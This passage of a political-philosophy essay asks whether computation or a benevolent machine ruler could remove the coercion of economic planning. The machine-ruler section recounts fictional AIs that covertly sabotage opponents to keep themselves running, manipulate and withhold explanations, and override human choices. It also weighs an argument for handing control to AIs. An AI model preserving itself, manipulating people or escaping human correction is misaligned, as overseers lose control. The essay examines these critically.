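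A planner could reply that lorries now transmit their positions automatically. Such technology can collect facts that somebody already knows and can pass on. It helps less with skills that people cannot describe, and it cannot supply facts that do not exist until somebody tries something, such as whether anyone would buy a new kind of chair. Lavoie's version of the argument is strongest here.

Another reply is that prices also lose information. *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) treats the price system as a kind of telecommunications network and examines how much information it loses. Joiners who see the price of oak rise can't tell from the price whether the shortage will last a week or ten years.

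Samothrakis concedes that the knowledge objection is "still very valid" but thinks it matters little for basic goods. Tastes in furniture vary widely, but nearly everyone needs food, shelter and electricity, and these needs change slowly enough to forecast. He proposes recalculating the plan every night from reports by factories and citizens. In his simulations, an ordinary computer could plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. He scores a plan by the need it meets worst, so plenty of milk cannot make up for a lack of heating.

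He would leave everything else to the market, so the carpenter could still find a private employer. That makes his proposal much less dangerous than a fully planned economy. But his model assumes that everyone involved wants to cooperate, so it does not cover what happens when someone refuses. He also does not address democracy.

### Can AI bring knowledge to the centre?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could weaken Hayek's argument by turning local know-how into data that a central office can copy, and by processing far more of that data than human managers could. Hayek's shopkeeper knew his customers better than a distant executive did, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn a great deal about its customers from sales records.

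They use a model of a company with a headquarters and *N* local managers, each running, say, a café. Headquarters can process information about *K* of the cafés. Let *λ* be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters coordinates her café with the others. Let *α* be the share of the value of her extra effort that she could realise without headquarters. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is more efficient whenever

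*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, if headquarters can process information from 50 of them, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better once coordination makes effort about 2.4 times as productive. If headquarters can process information from all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. When local knowledge cannot be transferred, in the model it is better to leave the cafés to their managers, as Hayek would have expected.

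The result concerns efficiency, but the model is also relevant to domination. A manager who owns her café can get a larger share of the proceeds by threatening to carry on alone, which she cannot do under central ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to lose bargaining power as control becomes more centralised. The city needs the carpenter's consent less if AI can copy her skill.

They cite Mrs. Fields Cookies as early evidence, since its headquarters used a computer system in the 1980s to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These cases show that central offices can run large organisations in detail, but not that they can do so without markets, because a retailer's computers rely on prices produced by other people's buying and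 selling.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machines do worse in rare situations with few records, and that in 2025 competent people still folded laundry more reliably than machines. They add that laws may require human decisions, but they expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well move knowledge away from the centre. A franchise's headquarters has its own unwritten expertise in marketing and supply chains. If AI made that expertise available to a restaurant owner, she might not need the franchise. He thinks this depends on how widely people get access to AI, which depends on competition and regulation. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a company can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism. That doubt seems justified, because a company can go bankrupt and its workers can leave,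 and the model includes no state that could stop them.

### Discovery without a planning board

Some socialists would give up the central board. Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, took this position in his New Left Review essay *Digital Socialism? The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*. He thinks socialists can use digital "feedback infrastructure", the systems that record what people do and want, to discover needs and solutions better than prices do. A passage in P2P Foundation's *Feedback Infrastructure for Non-Market Forms of Social Coordination* questions why the left should insist on central planning if a decentralised and "apparatchik-free" alternative is possible, and suggests that free access to AI and 3D printing would let people make new products on small budgets.

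Morozov's proposal is a better answer to Hayek than a faster computer, because it lets people try things that no planner has approved. If residents say they need wheelchair ramps, several workshops could offer designs without anyone ordering them to. But the workshops still need materials that others want, and the system needs a rule for who gets them. *From critique of economics to the primacy of social struggles in contemporary planning debates* objects from the left that Morozov's supposedly non-market institutions are market institutions as standard economics defines them. If so, his proposal avoids command in much the same way as Lange's did.

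The historian Aaron Benanav has proposed an economy that weighs several goals, including efficiency, ecology, care and free time. He complained that Morozov had portrayed him as fixing the weights in advance and leaving administrators to apply them. Morozov replied in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* that he had credited Benanav with wanting society to re-weigh these goals continually. Both therefore describe a plan open to revision, which avoids one of Popper's objections, but whoever has the authority to change the weights would still have a great deal of power.

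### A simulated contest between planning and markets

In June 2026, Fernández Salguero published a test of a planning program against two simulated markets. A computer generated economies with 150 sectors, 140 firms and seven groups of people with different needs. The planning program received slightly inaccurate figures for demand, used Leontief's method to calculate the required output and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms and prices adjusted over ten rounds. The second market, called a "meta-market", added stronger protection against shortages and smoother price changes.

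A separate program scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, then combined the scores using 25 different sets of weights. Lower scores are better.

| Result | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss in five test economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
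| Share of essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy and under every set of weights tested. Another program then searched for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption, bad data and other problems that would make the planner lose, and found none. The planner came closest to losing when capacity was scarce. It also won in each of a hundred additional economies.

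Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as proof that planning works better. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm and no firm could enter them, while the planner set output for every sector. The planner also received the true figures for capacities and for what each industry needs from the others, along with an average of hidden local information. This is much of what Hayek said no centre could collect. Firms did not have to buy their inputs from one another. Innovation appeared only as a penalty, so no system could discover a new product. Most of the test economies were of the same types as the training ones, and none used data from a real country.

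The experiment used a single program as its planner, so despite the paper's title, it did not test polycentric planning, in which many partly independent bodies make decisions.

The experiment provides no evidence that computer planning avoids coercion, mainly because its code set the planner's rights violations to zero. The planner could not lose points for forced labour, censorship or refusing an appeal, whatever happened in the simulation. A separate test does support a narrower point about calculation, because it solved the equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

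### How much coercion computation could remove

Better calculation can remove coercion that results from inconsistent figures in a plan. Suppose the planners in the two-good economy mistakenly order 150 units of steel instead of 170. Builders then get 84 units instead of 100, and officials have to decide who goes without and stop them from taking steel anyway. Correct figures would prevent this, and managers would no longer face punishment for missing impossible targets. Existing computers can probably do the arithmetic if the data are accurate.

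Discovering what people want and which new ideas will work is harder. Sensors and sales records can reveal much that Soviet planners did not know, especially about basic goods, but collecting the information may itself require pressure. Samothrakis's system relies on every citizen reporting present and future demands daily, or on finding them out in some other way. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) warns that centralising information makes it easier to centralise authority, and with it "inequality, corruption or even totalitarianism". If the carpenter has an idea for a new kind of roof, past data cannot show whether it will work, so she needs timber and the freedom to try it. The city could set timber aside for experiments, but the planners would have to give up some control.

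Computers help least with incentives. A perfect calculation gives the carpenter no reason to work in the laundry. A computer might quickly find the wage at which enough people would volunteer, but the city would have to be willing to pay it. A city that offers identical terms for every job and insists on filling every post will have to force somebody to work whenever too few people volunteer.

The same applies to managers who exaggerate their needs. In one part of Fernández Salguero's experiment, simulated participants did worse by lying than by telling the truth, but only because the program checked their reports and penalised discrepancies. He assumed that nobody could corrupt the checks. More accurate checks might reduce wrongful punishments, but the city would have to watch people more closely.

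Computation could therefore remove much of the coercion that comes from shortages and faulty plans. It would do little for people punished for opposing their government, because ending shortages does not make a ruler easier to criticise or remove.

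## The case for a benevolent machine ruler, and the objection from domination

Some writers think being able to remove a ruler would matter less if the ruler were a machine, because a good enough machine would give people little to complain about. One of the best-known versions of this idea is in the science-fiction book *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), where Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, thinks a robot would make the best possible head of government because it would be "incapable of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice".

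Asimov and later writers offer four main premises in support of this view:

1. A machine has no ambition and no family or class to favour.
2. It can know things that no human planner could.
3. Machines can produce so much that people have few resources left to fight over.
4. A machine can treat each person differently, while human planners have to apply a few rules to everyone.

### A ruler with nothing to gain

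A human planner may want a promotion, a job for his nephew or revenge on a rival. Hayek thought a planned economy would reward officials who were willing to do bad things, but his argument would not apply to a machine that wanted no reward. Popper's argument against planning depends on rulers who would rather use force than admit that people had suffered for nothing, whereas a machine without pride could drop a failed plan.

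Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that machines could have virtues as well as lack vices. Adelstein wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He argues that evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas engineers can give an AI moral aims from the start, so there is less of a limit on how honest or compassionate it could be. He finds today's AIs nicer and more reflective than people. He would generally prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI, to those of most presidents, though he thinks it is not yet coherent enough for the job. But an AI's good behaviour when giving advice is weak evidence of how it would behave if it controlled the police.

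A machine without ambition could still have a reason to hold on to power. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, four giant computers called the Machines run the world economy under a law against harming humanity. War and famine have ended, but small things start to go wrong. A canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and the steel industry produces 20,000 tons too much. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, discovers that several of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and he suspects them of sabotage. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make applicants for such posts swear that they are not members.

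Calvin tells him that the Machines are causing the errors themselves. Losing the Machines would wreck the economy and harm humanity, so their first duty is to protect themselves. They are therefore easing their opponents out of important jobs. Rama Vrasayana loses his factory to a more efficient rival because his Machine did not warn him to modernise, and he takes a lesser job at lower pay. The engineer Villafranca gets the blame for a cave-in, although he insists that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time.

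The Machines use much less force than Byerley would have, and nobody goes hungry. But Byerley's ban would have been public and would have needed a congress's agreement. Villafranca cannot fight a decision that nobody knows the Machines have made. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth and nobody believed him. Calvin also suspects that Byerley is a robot. If he is, a robot head of government has just proposed to outlaw an organization that one of his own deputies calls harmless, which counts against Calvin's claim that such a ruler would be incapable of tyranny.

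Even if the machine has no class or family, its owners do. A commenter on the essay at Forethought objected that whoever can rewrite an AI's values would capture every institution the AI runs. Bribing a minister, by comparison, corrupts only one ministry. The author replied that an AI under the sway of a giant corporation would presumably not be virtuous, so he would not want to give it power. The commenter answered that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait for governments to hand over power, then take control of it.

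Bentham's Bulldog suggests two safeguards. Several countries could build the AI together, or governments could require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before governments hand over power. Both would make it harder for one company to write its own interests into the machine at the start, but they offer less protection against somebody changing it ten years later.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

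In Asimov's Eastern Region, one Machine plans the food supply of 1.7 billion people. Much of the food comes from about two thousand strains of yeast, each with its own requirements, and the Machine has to predict which flavours will become fashionable. Waste is less than 0.1 per cent of output. A real computer that could do this would answer Mises's objection to central planning and much of Hayek's argument about knowledge.

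Asimov saw that some knowledge would be hard to collect. One of his officials describes cotton buyers who pull a tuft from a bale, feel it, listen to it crackle and touch it with their tongues before assigning it to one of about a dozen classes. No chemist knows exactly what they are testing, and the buyers cannot explain it, so nobody can enter that knowledge into the Machine. A modern AI might learn to grade cotton from thousands of past examples without any explanation, but it would have more trouble with a fibre that nobody had graded.

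More knowledge also gives a ruler more power over the people it knows about. Calvin explains that when an executive ignores a Machine's advice, his disobedience becomes part of the Machine's data. If a steel director always produces ten tons less than the Machine recommends, the Machine can recommend ten tons more than its target. He believes he has used his own judgment, but his output matches the target exactly. This is manipulation, and it leaves him no effective way to disobey.

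Nobody can inspect the Machines either, because each is the result of ten steps in which one artificial brain helped to design the next. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the steel error, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin concludes that the Machine has an explanation but is withholding it because it thinks people would be happier not knowing. Popper had warned that people become afraid to criticise planners, who then stop hearing about their mistakes. A well-informed machine might avoid that problem and still leave its citizens unable to find out what it was doing.

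The Scottish novelist Banks (1994), in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, explained the failure of planning differently. He thought a planned economy could be more productive than a market and morally better, because a market treats unemployed people the same way as unneeded materials. In his view, real planned economies had always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in setting the goals and designing the plans, and more computing power would not supply that participation.

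### Abundance

Banks set several novels in the Culture, an imaginary civilisation of thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Conscious machines called Minds run its starships and many of its artificial worlds. Factories need almost no human labour, and people work only as a hobby. Most people live on rings millions of kilometres across. By Banks's figures, the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 of these rings, each with room for 50 billion people, which is enough for two and a half times the Culture's population.

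Abundance on this scale would answer Hayek's argument about the planning board. If there is enough steel for every flat and every hospital, nobody has to rank them. Abundance would also help the carpenter more than the other premises would, since a machine would do the laundry and the city would have no reason to send her to work there. But this benefit would come from automation, which a city could also have under an elected council. The third premise therefore supports using machines to produce things more than it supports letting them govern.

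Some conflicts would remain, such as two families wanting the only house on a headland or two people wanting to marry the same man. Kolakowski thought human needs grow without limit, so people would soon want things that even the Culture could not give to everyone. Banks also describes a disagreement that has nothing to do with resources. Before a war, the Culture's ships and habitats voted on whether to fight, and the minority broke away and declared itself neutral.

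Banks also changed the people of the Culture. Nearly all of them have altered genes, and he describes them as a species with "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry". He doubts that human beings could achieve anything similar. This gives some support to the critics who say a perfect society needs perfect inhabitants. We cannot tell from the novels how much of the Culture's peace comes from abundance and how much from its unusually reasonable citizens.

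A paradise built by machines may not be a utopia in Kolakowski's sense, because he required that human effort bring it about, which excludes a kingdom set up by God. People who build a machine to create the ideal society have arguably made that effort indirectly. The case looks more like divine rule if machines built for other purposes later create that society on their own initiative. The Culture would not qualify in either case, because Kolakowski also required that a utopia be regarded as beyond correction, and the Culture's people do not see it that way and can still vote to change it.

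### A separate plan for each person

A thousand officials cannot study the wishes of a million citizens, so they sort people into categories. Some of the coercion in a planned society comes from this sorting. A rule that sends surplus carpenters to laundries makes no exception for one who has a bad back or another who wants to stay near her mother. A machine could make a separate plan for each citizen, so it would not need people to be interchangeable, as they are in Deschamps's utopia. It could let some citizens eat together while others cooked at home.

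The Culture shows how far this could go. Most people there live for three or four centuries and then die, but they can choose instead to live for ever, copy their personality into a machine, or sleep, waking once every hundred years. People who crave power can play elaborate games in virtual worlds, where they have no power over real people.

Hayek would have seen a danger in a ruler that makes separate rules for each citizen. He valued general rules, such as a highway code, partly because officials cannot use them to single anyone out. With separate rules, the ruler can make life slightly worse for one critic without affecting anyone else, and the critic can't point to a neighbour in the same position who was treated better. Asimov's Machines treat Vrasayana and Villafranca this way.

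These premises could support a machine ruler in a single city. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single decision-making body at the top of the world order, whether human or machine. A singleton could prevent wars and arms races because it would have no rivals of equal rank. Asimov's four Machines come close to being a singleton, because each relies on the results of the others. But a singleton would also remove the protection that Nozick relied on, since people who can leave a badly run city would have nowhere to go to escape a world government.

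### Care that permits no refusal

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes machines that satisfy all four premises. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town under orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They want nothing for themselves. They do every job better than the residents can, provide whatever people need, and look after each household individually. Then they forbid anything that might hurt someone, including driving, cooking, and opening the doors of one's own house. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. At the end, the main character tells them he is perfectly happy so that they will not operate on him.

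The story shows that the four premises are not enough, because a ruler could have no selfish motives and still refuse to let anyone take a risk. The humanoids would never send the carpenter to a laundry, but they would take away her saw. A story cannot show how likely this is, but the case for a machine ruler still needs a fifth premise, that the machine lets people refuse its help.

Banks supplies this premise when he says that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory". The Culture has no laws, so people enforce good behaviour by not inviting offenders to parties and by publishing sarcastic stories about them. Anyone can propose a vote on any subject, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. Those who dislike the Culture may leave.

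His own description does not fully support this. A murderer is offered treatment and also given a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for the rest of his life to stop him from killing again. That is coercion on any ordinary definition, though it is milder than prison and most people would think it justified. People who leave lose access to the Culture's technology, and one of its agencies supervises their entry into another society and may interfere later. On the starships, humans' status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when humans ask for a detour to see an exploding star.

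*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, concludes that all power in the Culture belongs to the Minds. Banks says power there is widely distributed, and his citizens do vote on important questions. But machines usually carry out the decisions, and if the Minds ignored a vote, the humans could not make them comply, so their freedom depends on the Minds continuing to respect it.

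### Why a kind superintelligence would still be a master

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) is about this dependence. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of computers taking control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, have looked for ways to make it friendly. Sparrow, a philosopher, thinks this would not solve the problem, because people would still be in the position of pets, however kindly the AI treated them.

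He relies on Pettit's account of domination, under which power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to consider the interests and opinions of those it affects. A law that citizens can challenge and repeal may interfere with them without dominating them, while a benevolent dictator dominates them even if he leaves them alone.

One reply is that the machine could ask people what they want and then do it, like a civil service under an elected government. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The ruler has to give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens have to be able to check its power if they are not convinced. Their ultimate check on a government is that they can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, people would still depend on its goodwill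 even if it consulted them every day.

Engineers might instead build a machine that would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case stretches ordinary ideas about freedom to their limits. He still thinks people would be unfree if the machine had the power to harm them and could ever come to want to, and he doubts that anyone could rule out such a desire in a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be risky, since its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. He adds that a machine with such limits might not be a genuine agent. In that case, Pettit would look for the people behind it, and the engineers who chose the limits might be the masters.

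Calvin also defends machine rule against Byerley's complaint that humanity has lost its say in its own future. She replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces it did not understand. This defence works if a system can dominate people without a master. It fails on Pettit's view, because a drought has no will and so cannot be a master, and a machine that decides what the drought once determined gives people a master they did not have before.

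A reader commenting at Forethought raised a stronger objection, that most people already have almost no influence on politics yet still make choices about their own lives, and that they could conceivably have more such choices under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius". This is plausible, since the carpenter might prefer a machine that lets her choose her job to an elected council that assigns her one. Sparrow could accept that the machine would leave her better off in that respect, as a slave with a lazy owner may have more leisure than a free labourer. Her single vote has almost no effect, but she and her neighbours can remove the council together, and they could not remove the machine.

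Sparrow's argument therefore shows that people would lose one kind of freedom under a superintelligent ruler, however well it behaved. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept this loss. Many would accept it if the alternative were a famine. He mainly objects to people who list the benefits of friendly AI without counting the loss.

### Would the argument also apply to God?

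Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to want God not to exist. He defines God minimally as a being who can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life without permission, and nobody could overthrow him. People could not look him in the eye as equals, which is Pettit's everyday test for whether one person dominates another. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument but hopes that God exists must give up the argument or the hope, or find a relevant difference between God and a machine ruler.

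Luck looks for a difference and finds none, so he questions the assumption that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines two futures in which advanced technology corrupts humanity, and people decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests and the attack goes ahead, while in the second the AI can do so and stops the attack. He thinks the second future is better even though the AI dominates humanity. He argues that people should want "optimal freedom", under a ruler who leaves them as free as possible but interferes when that is right.

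Luck compares this to parenthood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing parents' power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's lives would mean giving up more important things, such as care and intimacy. In her view, parents should have this power but dominate their children as little as they can. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Another difference is that the subjects of a superintelligence might never outgrow its power as children outgrow their parents'.

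The comparison with God also has limits. Someone who dislikes the idea of an all-powerful ruler in heaven can accept Luck's conclusion and keep Sparrow's argument. For believers, God is good by definition, but a machine is good only if its makers succeeded, and they might wrongly believe they had. A company could also own the machine and sell access to it, which is not true of God. Luck's God doesn't have to do anything, whereas a machine government makes binding decisions every day. The carpenter has more reason to object to a ruler who assigns her a job than to one who only has the power to do so.

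Luck's example of the alien war supports something much narrower than government by machine. His AI stops people from killing others, as a police force might, but the city's computer overrules the carpenter for her own supposed good or for the city's convenience. To justify overruling people on those grounds, Luck's ruler would have to identify which reasons are good enough, and citizens would have to trust its judgment. Goodwin's planners were in the same position when they claimed to know people's real interests.

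Still, Luck succeeds in showing that domination, though a serious drawback, is not enough by itself to prove that a friendly superintelligence would be worse than the alternatives. He does not claim that such an AI would be good, and he is not confident that it would be the right kind of ruler.

### The case for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on moral questions and change their values when they find good reasons to, and that this would be worth the loss of human control. He argues that these AIs may be virtuous, and that their intelligence and speed would help because technology may soon move too fast for human governments. He adds that almost every past society did things that later generations found horrifying, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

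He considers a compromise in which humans decide and an AI advises them. He rejects it as a permanent arrangement, comparing it to giving an amateur a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works for questions with an agreed goal, such as how to stop an epidemic, because the champion and the amateur both want to win. But when the carpenter refuses the laundry, she may fully understand the plan and want something else.

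The essay also says that AIs would be most useful where people are most opposed to their advice. In one of its examples, people would go on ignoring the suffering of wild animals even if a superintelligence told them how much it mattered. This view is consistent, but it undermines any hope that a wise machine would rarely have to override anyone. If the machine is valuable mainly because it corrects errors that people refuse to correct, it will have to coerce them, manipulate them, or act where they cannot stop it.

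He responds to the charge that this disenfranchises humanity by arguing that most future minds may be digital and that humans left in control might treat them terribly. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns against taking the number literally. Even if the chance of such a future were one in a million, the estimate would imply an expected billion digital minds for every human. He concludes that handing over control would benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a say.

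Berlin feared this kind of calculation because a large enough imagined benefit can justify almost any harm. The essay proposes taking away people's political control, which is far less severe than the killings Berlin had in mind, and it would still let humans govern the solar system as they like. But humans could not enforce that agreement if the machines broke it.

### Conditions for a transfer of power

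Bentham's Bulldog does not want anyone to hand power to AIs until there is strong evidence that they are not secretly pursuing other goals, that their preferences are stable, and that they have already made good decisions where little was at stake, such as in running a company. He would also want them to be highly intelligent, good at philosophy and unwilling to lock in their present values forever.

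He acknowledges that current systems fail at least one of these conditions because their preferences are not consistent over time. They also make things up and struggle with long tasks, though he would be surprised if those faults lasted.

None of these faults requires ambition. A machine with no relatives to promote and no class to serve could still exceed its authority because it misread an instruction or pursued a task too single-mindedly. A citizen would not care much whether a machine cancelled an election out of ambition or because it misunderstood its powers. The case for a machine ruler depends on the machine staying within its limits, which a lack of selfish motives does not guarantee.

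If a machine ran a company well, that would not prove much about how it would govern a country. A machine being tested does not control the courts or the people testing it, and it might behave differently if it did.

People can withdraw a machine that fails its trial only while they still control it. Bentham's Bulldog would keep this check by making an early transfer of power reversible, through a legal process that let humans take charge again. The alternative, listed in Forethought's summary of a podcast with him, is to "tie ourselves to the mast" and give up the option of taking back control. A legal process would protect people only if they could enforce it against the machine. If they could, the machine would not be their master in Sparrow's sense, but whoever could switch it off might be. A company with that ability would have power over everyone the machine governed. Giving it to an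 elected parliament would be safer, and would still leave the final authority with humans.

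## Whether utopian aims and state planning have caused repression

No machine has yet governed a country, so nobody knows how one would treat citizens who refused its plan. Among human governments since about 1900, some have tried to remake whole societies, some have taken over whole economies, and many have killed or imprisoned large numbers of people. It is hard to tell whether utopian aims and planning caused the repression or whether the same governments would have been repressive anyway.

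### Killing in the name of security

In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, the political scientist Leader Maynard (2022) studies the worst form of repression: large, coordinated campaigns of violence that systematically target civilians. He cites estimates that such campaigns have killed between 80 and 200 million people since the start of the twentieth century. By comparison, about 34 million soldiers died in battle during that century.

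He counts Popper, Berlin and Arendt among the writers who blamed such killing on extraordinary goals, such as transforming society. Sceptics reply that few killers hold any ideology deeply. Some think any ruthless government may kill civilians to win a war or stay in power, while others stress orders, routine and pressure from comrades.

Leader Maynard disagrees with both camps. He argues that governments kill civilians mostly for an ordinary motive, to protect themselves or their people from supposed enemies. But in his view, they treat a whole population as the enemy only under the influence of what he calls a hardline ideology. It portrays certain civilians as dangerous, guilty of crimes and not really part of the community. It presents killing them as a soldierly duty that has no alternative and will bring great benefits later.

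His example is the Ottoman genocide of the Armenians in 1915–17. Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia in the First World War. But the vast majority of Armenians did not side with Russia, and other European empires with similar fears about their minorities did not try to annihilate them. The war alone therefore cannot explain the genocide.

Two of his four main cases involve no plan for an ideal society. Britain and the United States bombed German and Japanese cities to win a war. The military government of Guatemala massacred Maya villagers to defeat a guerrilla movement, and many Maya joined the guerrillas as a result. The other two cases are Stalin's Soviet Union and the Rwandan genocide. He says in King's College London's *New book examines the factors that drive people to commit atrocity* (2022) that mass killings are "security-centric strategies" with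 "very few exceptions".

So a government can commit mass murder without utopian aims. Such aims might still raise the risk. Leader Maynard's detailed case studies are a reasonable way to find out what the killers were thinking, but they cannot show whether utopian aims make killing more likely, because they only cover places where killing happened. Mass killing is also only part of repression. A study of mass killing would leave out More's island, even though it requires passports and bans private political meetings.

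### Stalin's terror

The Soviet Union is a hard case for the view that killers mainly seek security, because its rulers did want to build a new kind of society. Leader Maynard's *Ideologies and Mass Violence* (2014) reports that state security alone killed at least 1.8 million people between 1930 and 1953, and that famines for which the state was largely responsible killed some 1.45 million Kazakhs and several million Ukrainians. From 1929 to 1932 the main targets were "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants. In 1937 and 1938 they were party members, ethnic minorities and people whom the police called "socially harmful elements".

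Leader Maynard argues that even this terror was mainly an effort to secure the Soviet state against threats its leaders believed it faced. They seem to have been sincere, since archival documents show that they said the same things in private as in public. But the purge of the Red Army left it badly weakened when Germany invaded four years later. Leader Maynard takes such self-defeating violence as a sign that the leaders' ideology shaped what they saw as a threat.

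Other explanations give ideology little or no role. The historian Jörg Baberowski traces the violence ultimately to Stalin's psychopathology. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2006), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, model the terror as a dictator's calculation. A dictator can eliminate citizens who might oppose him instead of adapting his programme to them, as an elected politician would. How many loyal people he kills depends partly on how well his police can identify opponents. If 50 people in a town of 1,000 oppose the regime, and the police pick out 80 per cent of them but also 10 per cent of everyone else, they arrest 40 opponents and 95 loyal citizens. A dictator who is frightened enough may accept those 95 wrongful arrests to remove the 40 opponents.

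This calculation involves no utopia. But it takes the number of opponents as given and does not ask what turned them against the regime.

### How a plan can create enemies

Many of the people Stalin's police targeted in 1937 were victims of an earlier attempt to remake the countryside. In 1929 the government began a mass campaign to force peasants into collective farms. Officials deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks, or rich peasants, in 1930 and 1931, including many who were not rich but had resisted the campaign. Some later escaped or came home, and they had good reason to hate the regime. In July 1937, when the leaders feared war, the secret police ordered local branches to arrest about 269,000 former kulaks, criminals and other suspects and to shoot about 76,000 of them, quotas that Moscow later raised.

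The people who gave this order probably thought of it as a security measure. But without the campaign against the kulaks, there would have been no former kulaks to fear. Leader Maynard's theory allows for this, because he says that what a government tries to secure depends on its idea of the political community and its purposes. A government committed to abolishing private farming may see a peasant who wants his cow back as a threat to the state. Popper's argument therefore holds in a modified form, in which the plan provokes resistance and the rulers then treat that resistance as a security problem.

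The political scientist Benjamin Valentino takes a similar view in *Final Solutions* (2004). In a passage that Leader Maynard quotes, he calls mass killing "an instrumental policy" that leaders use to achieve their most important goals and counter what they see as their most dangerous threats. Ideology can supply those goals. Valentino thinks communist governments killed on a huge scale when they tried to change millions of people's lives quickly and against their will. He points out that most communist governments never committed mass killing, which he defines as at least 50,000 deaths within five years.

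If he is right, how much a plan takes from people, and how fast, matters more than how perfect a society it promises. Governments without a blueprint can also make enemies by taking from people, as in the colonies Sargent describes, where settlers took the land.

The historian Eric Weitz gives utopian goals more weight. Schwartz's *Review Essay of A Century of Genocide* summarises Weitz's comparison of the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and Serbia during the Bosnian war. Weitz finds utopian hopes at the core of the killing, together with rigid ideas of race and nation. A vision of a purified society implies that some people have no place in it, whatever they have done. Soviet officials sorted people by class, nationality and political loyalty. They treated a charge of sabotage as a sign of what kind of person the accused was, so actual guilt hardly mattered. The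 Khmer Rouge wanted "one single nation and one single language". About 1.5 million of Cambodia's 7.9 million people (about 19 per cent) died under their rule.

The word "utopia" does not fit all four cases equally well. Schwartz describes the Serbian aim as territorial, not utopian. Weitz says that the Soviet Union under Stalin never became a "genocidal regime" like Nazi Germany, and Schwartz links this to the possibility of "re-education", which allowed a few prisoners to leave the camps. The belief that people could change may therefore have saved some prisoners, although Popper feared planners who try to mould people to suit their society.

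In Nazi Germany, hope for an ideal future and fear of enemies went together. Leader Maynard's 2014 work quotes leaders who said that Germany faced annihilation and supporters who expected the new Reich to bring peace to the world. Doctors justified a programme that killed more than 70,000 disabled people partly by saying it would save money and add to medical knowledge. Someone who expects an enormous benefit, as in Berlin's argument, and also expects an enormous disaster if he does nothing will accept almost any harm. When the same people held both beliefs, it is hard to say which belief led to the killing.

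War complicates the comparison too. The Bolsheviks took power during the First World War and then fought a civil war, and the Khmer Rouge came to power after a civil war and American bombing. According to an essay published by Rorotoko, the First World War led all the countries fighting it to expand economic controls, surveillance, propaganda and state violence, which later became prominent features of the Soviet system. Some practices that seem to result from socialist ideals may therefore have begun in wartime.

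Other historians still see the ideals as important. *Genocide in Stalinist Russia and Ukraine, 1930–1938* (2023) presents the killing as part of Bolshevik projects to build a state and refashion society. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Stalinism owes as much to "the Western utopian tradition" as to Russia's history of arbitrary rule. Historians can't determine how much each of these causes contributed from the history of a single country.

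### When grand schemes become disasters

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott asked why so many large schemes to improve people's lives had gone badly wrong. He thought the worst disasters combined four things:

- Officials had made society "legible", using tools such as maps, censuses and permanent surnames to find out who and what they governed.
- Planners had great confidence that science could redesign society, an outlook Scott calls high modernism.
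- An authoritarian state was willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
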